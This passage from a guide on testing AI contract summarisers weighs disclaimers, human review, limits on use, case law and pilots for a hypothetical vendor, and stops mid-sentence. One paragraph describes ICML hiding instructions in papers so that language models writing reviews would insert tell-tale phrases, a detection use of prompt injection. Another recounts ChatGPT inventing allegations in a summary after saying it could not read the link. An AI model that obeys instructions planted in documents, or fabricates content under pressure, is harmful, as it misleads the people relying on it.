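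The simulated system should include every step that a customer's file goes through. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), an account of testing customer-service agents with simulated conversations, reports that batches of 100 conversations ran in under ten minutes and caught a faulty server configuration before release. But the testers replaced some of the agents' tools with imitations, so they did not test the real systems behind those tools. The contract vendor would leave a similar gap if it reused text extracted from last month's scans, because a new version of the scanning software could misread a notice period before the summariser received it.

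## When a disclaimer or human review can replace testing

The contract vendor now expects about 3,000 summaries with material errors every month, and about 100 severe errors. It could spend months fixing and retesting the summariser, or it could print "AI-generated. May contain errors. Check the contract before acting" under every summary and leave the checking to its customers' purchasing managers. The disclaimer would cost almost nothing, so this section considers when it would be enough.

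### Three jobs of a disclaimer

A disclaimer can inform readers that a summary may be wrong, change what they do with it, or move legal responsibility for errors from the vendor to the customer. It may achieve one of these without the others. For example, a clause in the terms of service might protect the vendor in court even if no manager has read it, and a manager who knows that summaries contain errors might still never check one against the original contract.

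ServiceNow (2023), which sells workflow software to businesses, warned in the model card for its summariser that summaries may be inaccurate, leave out key information or include irrelevant text, and asked for a person to review them. The company evaluated the model with two automatic measures, ROUGE and BERTScore, but the card gives no scores or error rate. Customers therefore learn what kinds of error to look for, but not how often to expect them.

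A general warning tells most people little they don't already know. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Some respondents wanted more specific information, and one wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong." A vendor can answer that only if it has measured its model's error rate, so an informative disclaimer depends on testing.

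### The case for relying on a disclaimer

Checking 3,000 summaries for severe errors takes 750 hours at 15 minutes each, and the vendor has to repeat much of that work when the summariser changes. A small company that summarises its own meetings could spend more on the test than it would ever lose to errors.

Customers also know better than the vendor how they use the summaries. One customer may use them only to sort contracts into folders, while another uses them to decide which suppliers to drop. The vendor's average error rate is a poor measure of reliability for either use, and each customer can better judge how much checking its own decisions need.

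There is some evidence that people check AI output more when errors would matter more. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 people, a quarter described checking output according to the likely consequences of an error, and participants often skipped checking when little depended on the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people reported that a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check.

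Delay also deprives readers of a useful tool. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) had people read about historical events and then tested what they remembered. Those who read AI summaries scored higher than those who read an expert's blog post in one experiment and a Wikipedia article in another.

The arguments for relying on a disclaimer or human review are convincing for some uses. Suppose a summariser sends notes of a team meeting to the six people who attended, an hour after it ended. If the notes assign a task to the wrong person, someone will probably notice and reply with a correction, and only a few minutes will be lost. In this case, a short trial and a disclaimer could sensibly replace a test on thousands of meetings.

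### What has to be true

A disclaimer suits the meeting notes because of five facts about the readers and the errors. The vendor can check whether each fact also holds for contracts.

| Condition | How to test it | Supplier contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The source document is at hand | See whether readers can open it from the summary | Yes, the customer uploaded it |
| Readers can notice the errors | Give readers summaries with known errors and count how many they find | Doubtful, especially for omissions |
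| Readers do check | Record how often they open the source and which pages they read | Only sometimes |
| Harm is small and reversible | Ask customers what past errors cost and whether they could undo them | Usually, but not if a manager wrongly cancels a five-year contract |
| Nobody outside the arrangement bears the harm | List everyone who would lose from each kind of error | No, a supplier could lose its contract |

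If any of the five conditions is false, a disclaimer is a poor substitute for testing. The last condition is easy to overlook. A supplier that loses a customer because of a false summary never saw the summary, so could not check it, and did not agree to the vendor's terms.

The conditions can also change. A team may start sending its meeting notes to a colleague who missed the meeting while on holiday and so can't notice a wrong task. The notes then need a new assessment, even though neither the summariser nor the disclaimer has changed.

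### Whether readers check

Survey figures on checking are fairly encouraging. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, although only 13% said they always did. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 47.7% of participants said they always verified work-related output.

People may overstate how often they check a model's output, and studies that observed them working found less checking than people report. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes a small study in which beginners made charts with ChatGPT. Several voiced doubts about its output but rarely verified it. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), people who used only a chatbot to answer questions made almost no attempt to verify its answers. People who also searched the web verified more, but verifying an answer did not correlate significantly with getting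 it right.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that personal habit was the most important influence on checking. Some participants tended to verify answers and others tended not to, whatever the context, and people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to consult other sources. So if the vendor finds that managers check 20% of summaries, it could be that one manager in five checks everything and the other four check nothing. Human review would then not protect a customer whose only purchasing manager never checks.

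People may also check less over time. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents had stopped checking because the answers had usually been right. If 0.2% of summaries contain a severe error, a manager who reads ten a week will see one about once a year. After fifty weeks without a serious problem, the manager could easily decide that checking is a waste of time.

Others objected that checking uses up the time that AI saves. One respondent wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". This objection is serious for the contract vendor, because its product is meant to save managers from reading contracts.

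### Experiments on warnings

The vendor could add a prominent warning to encourage managers to check more often. General warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects of those reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). The paper, a review of experiments, separates three things that researchers often mix up: whether people suspect an error, whether they check, and whether the answer still affects their decision.

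In a trial by Kıyak and others, medical students made diagnoses with help from ChatGPT. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not detectably change how they used its advice. Bo and others gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and on estimating quantities from pictures. In some versions of the task, a permanent disclaimer reduced reliance on wrong advice, as did highlighting words for which the model's uncertainty was high. However, neither generally made people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants grew more confident after a poor decision. People who distrust everything will reject correct summaries as well as wrong ones.

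*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on a different problem, flattery. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A second banner, warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 standard deviations, a change that could be due to chance.

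That result is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The 95% interval for the second change runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Flattery about a quarrel is also harder for a reader to check than a date in a contract.

*First Impressions* (2026) is closer to the contract example, because participants made decisions using AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most were sceptical of the summaries and ranked them below the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them above the reviews. They also often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. A warning that makes readers more sceptical may do little for people who are already sceptical and don't realise a summary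 has affected them.

More specific help seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and others in which people got better at detecting an AI system's errors, in three kinds of task, when they were told where it tended to fail. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which showing sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. Sources probably help because they make an answer quicker to check, whereas an explanation can make a wrong answer sound complete.

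The contract vendor could apply both findings in one notice: "This contract has an amendment. Check the minimum purchase in clause 9 against page 3 of the amendment", with a link to each page. This gives the manager a specific two-minute check instead of a general warning to be careful. But the vendor can write the notice only because its own tests found severe errors in 4% of summaries of amended contracts, so, as with the error rate, a more useful disclaimer requires more testing.

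### How many errors get past the readers

Suppose managers check 20% of summaries against the contract and find 70% of the errors in those they check. If they choose which summaries to check without regard to whether they contain errors, the number of faulty summaries that pass each month is

$$3{,}000 \times (1 - 0.20 \times 0.70) = 2{,}580$$

The managers catch 420 faulty summaries, which lowers the share of all summaries that mislead someone from 6% to 5.2%, still above the vendor's limit of 5%. At the same rates, they miss 86 of the 100 severe errors, which is above the limit of 50.

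In practice managers won't choose at random. If they mostly check high-value contracts, they will prevent more of the large losses than these figures suggest. If they check only summaries that look odd, as 11% of respondents to Kelley and colleagues' question said they did, they may do worse than random. A summary that omits a renewal clause doesn't look odd, and training on human feedback may have removed the clumsy sentences that would have made managers suspicious.

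Checking also takes time. If each check takes the 20 minutes that the summary was supposed to save, checking 10,000 summaries a month takes about 3,300 hours. An ordinary material error takes five hours to fix, so catching 420 of them saves 2,100 hours. On these figures, the managers would lose time by checking at random, unless they also prevented some very expensive errors. If links to the relevant clauses cut each check to five minutes without reducing the share of errors found, 10,000 checks would take about 830 hours, less than the 2,100 saved.

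### Human review as a required step

A disclaimer lets each reader decide whether to check a summary. A customer can instead require someone to compare a summary with its contract before anyone acts on it. If reviewers examined all 50,000 summaries and still found 70% of the errors, 900 faulty summaries (1.8% of the total) would pass, as would 30 of the 100 severe errors. Both figures are within the vendor's limits, but at 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 16,700 hours a month, and customers would gain little over reading the contracts themselves.

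Reviewing only the amended contracts is more realistic. There are 2,500 a month, so the work takes about 830 hours, or 21 hours for the average customer. All ten severe errors in the vendor's targeted test were in summaries of amended contracts, so this review would reduce the estimated number of severe errors from 100 to 30. It would not reduce the upper bound on severe errors in ordinary contracts, where the vendor has checked too few summaries to rule them out. It would also leave most of the 3,000 material errors uncorrected, unless they are also concentrated in amended contracts.

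This estimate depends on reviewers catching 70% of errors, a rate the vendor has to measure. It could give reviewers a set of summaries that includes 60 with known errors and count how many they find. If they find 42, the Wilson interval for their success rate is 57% to 80%, and between 20 and 43 of the 100 severe errors would pass. Reviewers who know they are in a trial will probably read more carefully than they do in normal work, so more errors may pass in practice. As in the preference test, the errors should come from the summariser's real output where possible.

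The way people work can show whether they are reviewing at all. Researchers who planted false information in an AI system's answers describe the results in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026). One of the tasks was to summarise an article. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the study had 77 participants, and those who relied too heavily on the AI tended to skip reading the material at the start and to copy whole paragraphs. Careful participants moved through the material in small steps. (A vendor that records only a click on "I have reviewed this summary" can't tell the two groups apart.)

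Software can make human review easier. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) argues that professionals need more than a highlighted possible error, because they still have to find the correct fact and rewrite the sentence. The system it describes matches individual facts in the summary to the testimony and suggests corrections. A similar tool for contracts could show a reviewer the summary's sentence on renewal next to the renewal clause. It wouldn't help with a clause the software failed to find, so the reviewer would still need the checklist of terms that raters use in testing.

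A good model and a competent person can also do badly together. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Bean and others in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people who used those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did no better than people who used their usual resources. Human review can therefore replace some testing of the summariser, but only if the vendor tests the summariser and its reviewers together. That test should use real managers and real summaries, and give the managers only the time they normally have.

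### When the reviewer relies on memory

Some reviewers have no source document to check a summary against. A doctor reviewing an AI scribe's note, for example, may have only their memory of the consultation. An experiment from September 2026 raises doubts about relying on memory to catch errors.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise two 25-second animated videos of a car hitting a pedestrian. All 20 summaries contained errors, and 19 did not mention the collision. The test showed what kinds of error occur, but two short clips are too few to estimate how often these models fail.

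The researchers then tested how such errors affect people's memory. Participants watched one of the videos, which differed mainly in whether the car approached a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary and answered questions about what they had seen. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers had edited the AI-written text to change the sign for some participants, so this was not an error that a model had made by itself.

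The main analysis covered 328 people. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. There were only two possible answers, so the second group did slightly worse than chance. Participants still remembered the video in general, since 96.6% of them correctly recalled that it took place in daylight, which the summaries did not mention.

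The researchers also told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. According to Khusainov's (2026) Russian account of the study for the site Medical Insider, 46.3% of people who read the misleading version were right when they believed AI had written it, and 43.4% when they believed a person had. The difference was not significant. If the two groups were about equal in size, with about 80 people in each, the label could have helped by as much as 18 percentage points without the researchers detecting it. Even that would have closed less than half of the gap between accurate and misleading summaries.

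The results from the 25-second video are more relevant to meetings and consultations than to contracts. A manager can reread a contract to settle the matter, but the people who attended a meeting or consultation may be the only check. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* offers some evidence from text. It describes an experiment in which people read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Small falsehoods in the chatbot's replies increased false memories of the article.

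A business that relies on attendees to correct its meeting summaries should keep the recording or transcript. It could also ask one person to write down the main decisions before reading the summary, as raters do when they list a contract's key terms first.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Changing what readers do is difficult, so a vendor may care more about the third purpose of a disclaimer, which is to shift legal responsibility. A US court considered disclaimers in a 2025 case that began with a false summary of a legal complaint.

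Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, an account by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents online, but after repeated requests it produced a summary. This summary described allegations of embezzlement against the foundation's treasurer, whom ChatGPT identified as Mark Walters, a radio host. The real complaint contained no such allegations. Riehl found within an hour and a half that the summary was false, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

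In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds.

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't read the link, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it met the stricter standard of fault that applies to public figures. The court rejected the idea that releasing a product known to make mistakes is negligent in itself.
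- Walters admitted that the summary had done him no harm.

The ruling shows that disclaimers can help to defeat a defamation claim when the reader knew about the risk and did not believe the output. It doesn't settle what happens when a reader believes a false summary and acts on it, which is the contract vendor's main problem, or whether a paying customer can recover a loss under its contract with a vendor. A state trial court made the ruling, so other courts don't have to follow it. In his law blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman considered the claim so weak that the opinion offers only limited insight into when developers might be liable.

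Disclaimers were only part of the reason OpenAI won. On negligence, Walters had not tried to rebut expert evidence that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and the court relied on that evidence. Goldman points out that smaller companies might find it harder to meet a standard that OpenAI effectively sets. A vendor that had skipped testing and printed a warning would have much less evidence to offer a court. Yaron Dori, a technology lawyer, notes that the expert also blamed the false summary partly on Riehl's prompts and his choice to ignore ChatGPT's warnings.

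Other tribunals have placed responsibility on the organisation or professional that used the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Blanchard and colleagues also describe courts that punished lawyers for filing documents with invented citations, including in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, December 2025). The courts faulted the lawyers for failing to verify their work. By the same reasoning, a customer that sends its supplier a false statement copied from a summary may be held responsible for it, whatever the vendor's notice said.

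### Disclaimers in contracts between businesses

A vendor usually limits its responsibility to customers through its contract rather than through the disclaimer under each summary. The vendor may promise no particular level of accuracy and cap its liability at a year's fees. If a customer paying £12,000 a year lost £300,000 because a summary led it to cancel a contract it was bound by, it could recover at most £12,000 under such a cap.

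Courts are more willing to enforce these terms between businesses than against consumers, but the limits depend on the governing law. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 allows a business that deals on its own standard terms to exclude or restrict liability for breach of contract only if it can prove that the term is reasonable. A court considers what the parties knew or should have known when they made the contract, so a vendor that had found severe errors in 4% of summaries of amended contracts, and didn't mention them, could find it harder to prove that its term was reasonable. No term can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence.

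The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows sellers of goods to disclaim certain implied promises about quality if the wording is clear and conspicuous. How far the code applies to software used online is less certain. Many states also refuse to enforce limits on liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

A disclaimer is a weak defence for a vendor whose advertising contradicts it. Texas pursued Pieces Technologies over its advertised error rates under a law on deceptive trade practices. Blanchard and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000 after claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. They add that advertising a tool as reliable can suppress the scepticism that the disclaimer is meant to create.

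A disclaimer, even a fully enforceable one, determines who pays for errors but doesn't prevent them. The customer can negotiate a higher liability cap, buy insurance or ask for a lower price, but needs to know the error rate to work out which of these is worthwhile.

### Why safety standards put warnings last

Engineers have faced the same choice for much longer. ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, sets out three steps for reducing a risk. Designers first remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, for example by using less force. They then add safeguards, such as a blade guard, against the hazards that remain. Warnings and instructions come last and cover only the risk that is left. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, uses the same order.

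The order reflects how much each measure depends on people. A guard protects workers even if they are tired, new or unable to read the sign, while a warning works only if each person notices, understands, remembers and follows it every time. The evidence on AI warnings suggests that many readers don't.

A design change to the summariser might combine each contract with its amendments before the model reads them. A safeguard might hold back a summary when an automatic checker finds a conflict. Suppose a design change removes a third of the 3,000 faulty summaries. That leaves 2,000 before managers check any, and 1,720 if they go on checking 20% of summaries. Without the design change, a warning that raised the share they check to 30% would leave 2,370, and an increase that large would be remarkable for a disclaimer.

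Warnings are still useful despite the ranking. Nobody knows how to design a summariser that never makes an error, and both standards require manufacturers to tell users about the remaining risks. A warning is also quick to add, so the vendor should warn its customers about amended contracts today and fix the problem afterwards. However, both standards have manufacturers identify hazards and assess risks before choosing how to reduce them. For the contract vendor, that means testing the summariser before writing the warning.

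## When limits on use can replace testing

Instead of warning managers about amended contracts, the vendor could stop summarising those contracts. This limit on use would spare managers from having to decide how far to trust a summary, which a warning would not do. If the limit holds, the summariser's error rate on amended contracts no longer affects anyone, so the vendor doesn't need to measure it.

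The limit provides no evidence about the summariser's reliability on the remaining contracts. Managers also lose the 20 minutes that each summary would have saved, or about 830 hours a month for 2,500 amended contracts. The limit removes the summariser's errors on those contracts, but managers will make some mistakes of their own when they read them.

### What a limit can restrict

| Limit on | Contract example | Can software enforce it? | Main weakness |
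|---|---|---|---|
| Document type | No amended contracts | Usually, because the vendor receives the file | Some amendments are hard to recognise |
| User | Only clerks who check invoices against prices | Partly, through logins | A clerk can forward a summary to a manager |
| Decision | No cancellation based on a summary alone | Rarely, because the vendor can't see what the manager does next | Nobody notices a breach |
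| Volume | 500 summaries a month | Easily | The error rate stays the same |
| Time | No amended contracts until a new version passes its test | Easily | Sales staff may press to lift the limit early |

A volume limit is the easiest to enforce and to misunderstand. Cutting output from 50,000 summaries a month to 500 would reduce the expected number of severe errors from 100 to 1, but each summary would be as likely to contain one as before. The limit is most useful when it leaves few enough summaries for someone to check them all. A limit on audience size works similarly. In its *Usage Guidelines*, AI21 Labs, which sells access to language models, forbids customers from posting generated text automatically where more than 100 people might see it, but allows a bot for a team's seven-person Slack channel.

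A limit also has to restrict something that causes the harm. OpenAI once capped the length of generated text because it worried about long misleading articles, but a pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations (*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, 2022). A ban on long contracts could fail in the same way if the severe errors come from amendments, which can be a single page.

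### Written bans and software blocks

The vendor can ban amended contracts in its terms and rely on customers to comply, or it can use software to check each file and reject amended contracts. Suppose the ban keeps out 80% of amended contracts and the software keeps out 99%.

| Limit | Amended contracts still summarised each month | Severe errors in them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 100 |
| Written ban | 500 | 20 |
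| Software block | 25 | 1 |

On these figures, either limit would bring the estimated rate of severe errors below 1 in 1,000, as would a ban that kept out just over half of the amended contracts. The figure of 100 is uncertain, since the vendor's targeted test gave an interval of 55 to 180. At 180, the written ban would leave 36 severe errors, and a ban would need to keep out about 73% of amended contracts to get below 1 in 1,000.

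The table assumes the contracts that get through are no riskier than the ones the limit stops. This may be wrong for the software block, which is most likely to miss amendments that are hard to recognise, such as a short letter that changes the minimum purchase. The summariser may well overlook the same letter. If half of the 25 remaining summaries contained a severe error, the block would leave 12 or 13 such summaries a month instead of 1.

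A block will also refuse some contracts that have no amendment. If it refused 3% of the 47,500 ordinary contracts, managers would have to read another 1,425 a month, and some managers would start looking for ways to bypass the block.

Neither limit on use changes what the vendor knows about ordinary contracts, so it still has to check about 3,000 summaries of them, and find no severe errors, to show that no more than 1 in 1,000 has a severe error. The limits don't resolve the question of material errors either, because even if every summary of an amended contract contained one, at least 500 of the 3,000 summaries with material errors would be of ordinary contracts.

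Choosing exclusions after a test can also bias the results. In any sample of 500 summaries, some group of contracts will have a high error rate by chance, and removing that group makes the model look more accurate on the remaining contracts than it is. A vendor that excludes a group because of its high error rate should test the model again on a new sample of the remaining contracts.

### Whether people follow written rules

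The 80% is an assumption, and the available evidence gives little reason to be confident in it. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked 720 online workers to summarise medical abstracts, and randomly assigned them to different rules and obstacles meant to limit language model use. They then used a classifier to estimate how many workers had a language model write the summary.

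| What the researchers did | Estimated use of a language model |
|---|---|
| No rule or obstacle | 27.6% |
| Asked workers directly not to use one | 24.0% |
| Disabled copying and pasting | 24.1% |
| Showed the abstract as an image | 21.5% |
| Asked directly and disabled copying and pasting | 15.8% |
| Asked directly and showed an image | 15.9% |

The request alone reduced use by about an eighth, and the request with an obstacle reduced it by about two-fifths. The obstacles only made cheating slower, so the experiment doesn't show how well a true block would work. Models that can read images have since made one of the obstacles much weaker. Crowd workers also have a stronger reason to break the rule than a purchasing manager who has a salary and an employer's contract to protect. Even so, a ban that people obey 80% of the time would be far more effective than the request was in this experiment.

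The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had a stricter rule and penalised violations. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in each submitted paper telling any language model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. They caught 506 reviewers using language models after agreeing not to, all of whom had either asked for that rule or said they didn't mind it. The organisers rejected 497 papers as a result.

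The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed some help from language models. The share among those who had agreed to the ban must therefore be higher. The method also catches only reviewers careless enough to give the whole file to a model and paste in its answer.

Surveys give very different figures for how many workers use AI in ways their employer doesn't allow. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that almost one in ten UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers in another survey admitted to using banned tools. Melbourne Business School reports that 48% of Australian employees who use AI said they had broken company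 policy with it, in a study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. TechInformed gives a similar figure for the whole study, which covered 48,000 people in 47 countries.

The surveys asked different groups different questions, so some of the gap is to be expected. None of them measured the share of amended contracts that customers would upload despite a ban, which is what the contract vendor needs to know. A manager who breaks a rule once a year and one who breaks it every day count the same in a survey. People also under-report. Of 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught by their most reliable signs, such as leftover text from the ChatGPT website, only 11 admitted it.

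Some employees probably break the rules because they don't know them. Only 30% of the Australian employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. A manager who is allowed to summarise 95% of contracts could easily forget that the other 5% are banned, so the vendor should state the ban on the upload page as well as in its terms.

### Testing the limit

The vendor can test its software block much as it tests the summariser. If the block stops 297 of 300 amended contracts, its estimated success rate is 99%, with a Wilson interval of 97.1% to 99.7%. Between 0.3 and 3 of the 100 severe errors would then remain if the missed contracts were of average risk.

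Lawyers should identify these 300 contracts by reading them. If the vendor finds them by searching for the word "amendment", and the block does the same, the test will leave out the same contracts that the block misses. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), a study of OpenAI's marketplace for custom chatbots, found a related weakness in OpenAI's ban on chatbots designed for romance. Several were openly listed under "girlfriend", and the researchers warned that sellers could replace a banned word with a synonym. Lawyers use synonyms without intending to deceive, because they also call amendments addenda, side letters and deeds of variation.

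Better recognition is feasible. Workday's *Reference* for its contract software lists amendments among the most common of the 240-plus contract types the software identifies by default. The vendor would still have to measure how often such a program is wrong on its own customers' files. It should also have people read a random sample of the contracts that the block lets through. If the block stopped only 80% of amended contracts, a sample of 500 would contain about five amended contracts.

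When the block refuses a file that contains a contract and its amendment, the manager might delete the amendment and upload the contract alone. The block would accept it, and the summary would accurately report terms that no longer apply. This is worse than having no block, because the summariser can't get the changed terms right without the amendment. The refusal message should therefore give the reason and tell the manager to read both documents. The vendor can also compare each new upload with recently refused files, and ask a few people who didn't build the block to try to get amended contracts past it.

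A block can also work in one part of a system and fail in another. Microsoft's Copilot Chat has a control that should stop it from processing emails labelled as confidential. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that a coding error let Copilot use such emails if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folder, although other folders appeared to be unaffected. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. Microsoft confirmed that Copilot had summarised confidential emails while the controls were switched on, according to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026).

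If customers can submit contracts through a web page, by email and in bulk, the contract vendor has to test all three routes. It could also submit a known amended contract by each one every day and raise an alarm if a summary comes back.

A customer that bought the product for supplier contracts may gradually start using it for leases and then employment contracts. Microsoft requires customers of its Azure OpenAI service to attest to any use they did not originally apply for, but this works only if the customer recognises the use as new. The contract vendor can check for itself by comparing each month's mix of documents and users with the mix it tested. If leases have grown from 1% of uploads to 10%, the error rate measured in the original test no longer applies.

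### OpenAI's early limits on summarisers

When OpenAI first sold access to its GPT-3 models in 2020, it relied heavily on limits because it could not anticipate every use. It launched the service as a private beta and reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended the application was and who would use it. Its suggested safety measures included restricting users, topics and the length of inputs and outputs.

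OpenAI set a particularly tight limit on summarisers. A developer who wanted to summarise lectures and meetings quoted the rule in the forum thread *ASR Output Punctuation and Summarization*. Summarisers that accepted any content were "generally not approved", and OpenAI only sometimes approved those that took a single paragraph of up to 150 tokens. The contract vendor's product would have had little chance of approval.

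In another thread, *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the 150-token limit applied to a user's whole text or to each request. The developer understood from a reply that splitting a 600-token text into four requests might be acceptable. Splitting a contract this way could separate a rule from its exception and cause new errors. The developer with the lectures suggested a more promising limit, a classifier to confirm that each transcript came from a lecture or a business meeting.

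OpenAI gradually relaxed these controls. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that in November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring. One argument for monitoring is that people use products in ways nobody predicted. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The early limits were mostly aimed at this kind of misuse, so they are a useful precedent for controlling who uses a summariser and for what. They provide no evidence that the approved summarisers were accurate.

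### Limits in current terms

Today's general policies would allow the contract summariser. OpenAI prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as law, insurance and employment without human review. A manager who decides after reading a summary, without opening the contract, is arguably a human reviewer. OpenAI also prohibits tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. When OpenAI introduced similar wording in 2025, it said it had not changed how GPT behaves, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, so the written rule had no matching block in the model.

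Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations about matters such as an individual's legal rights, health or job. It exempts internal summarisation that is not itself the final recommendation, and business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. The 2025 version exempted all dealings between businesses. Both versions are designed to protect individuals, and leave companies responsible for protecting themselves against financial losses from bad summaries.

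Terms written for summarisation products are more specific. Microsoft advises against using its summarisation service where factual accuracy is crucial unless people review the output, and tells customers to run their own tests. In *Characteristics and limitations for Summarization*, it adds that accuracy may be lower for scanned text, tables and less common languages. The service still accepts such documents and enforces limits only on size, with at most 25 documents per request. The licence for ServiceNow's 2023 summariser prohibits automated decisions that harm individuals' rights, which is hard for a vendor to enforce because it restricts decisions.

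A few products restrict summaries by document type. Luminary's software can combine a document with its amendments in one summary, but only for trusts, wills and three kinds of company agreement. It does this automatically only for documents uploaded after 1 October 2026, according to Luminary's *AI document summaries with amendments* (2026). For older ones, users have to link the amendments and put them in order by hand. This is a sensible way to introduce a difficult feature, but a user who forgets the manual step could read a summary of superseded terms. Workday's contract tool restricts questions instead, declining any that need information from outside the contracts (*Reference*, 2025).

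### Demonstrations and pilots

A limit on use can replace prior testing when it prevents anyone from relying on an unchecked summary. Excluding amended contracts, for example, prevents anyone from relying on unchecked summaries of them. A sales demonstration is also safe without prior testing if the vendor uses a sample contract and nobody makes a decision based on the summary. But if a prospective customer uploads a live contract and cancels it the next day based on the summary, the demonstration has become ordinary use.

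A small pilot is a harder case. Suppose the vendor has a new, untested summariser, and two customers agree to try it on 300 contracts over a month, with managers checking every summary. One could object that this is a test on customers, who are paying to find the vendor's mistakes. It could also harm suppliers who haven't agreed to take part, if a manager wrongly cancels their contracts.

The objection is partly right, because a pilot is a test. Its defenders can reply that three conditions change who bears the risk.

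- **Consent.** The customers know that nobody has measured the error rate, and they can leave without a penalty. The managers who will do the checking also agree, and their employer gives them time for it.
- **Full checking.** The manager reads the contract and makes the decision before opening the summary, then compares the two. At 20 minutes a contract, this takes 100 hours.
- **A stopping rule.** The vendor and the customers write down in advance what will end the pilot, such as a single severe error, and each customer can stop it without the vendor's permission.

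The order in which managers read the summary and make their decision matters most. An error rate of 6% gives 18 faulty summaries, and if managers read the summary first and find 70% of the errors, about 5 of those would still mislead someone. If they decide first, a wrong summary can't affect the decision, and the supplier is no worse off than before the pilot. Deciding first means customers give up the time savings they would eventually pay for, so the vendor has good reason to offer the pilot free.

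The stopping rule protects customers against frequent failures but not rare ones. If severe errors occur at the vendor's limit of 1 in 1,000, a pilot of 300 summaries has only a 26% chance of including one. By the rule of three, a pilot with no severe errors shows that their rate is probably below 1%, and only for contracts like the two customers'. If the managers then stop checking because the first 300 summaries looked good, the protection ends, and the vendor will have released the summariser based on only those 300 summaries.

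## Deciding on release and reporting the results to customers

The contract vendor now has a win rate, two error rates and several possible limits on use, and must decide whether to give customers the new summariser. Some results favour release and others don't, so the vendor needs a rule for combining them that it wrote down before seeing any of them.

### The release rule

The summariser has to meet every pass mark separately. If $L_i$ is the limit on one kind of error and $u_i$ is the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate, the vendor releases the summariser only if

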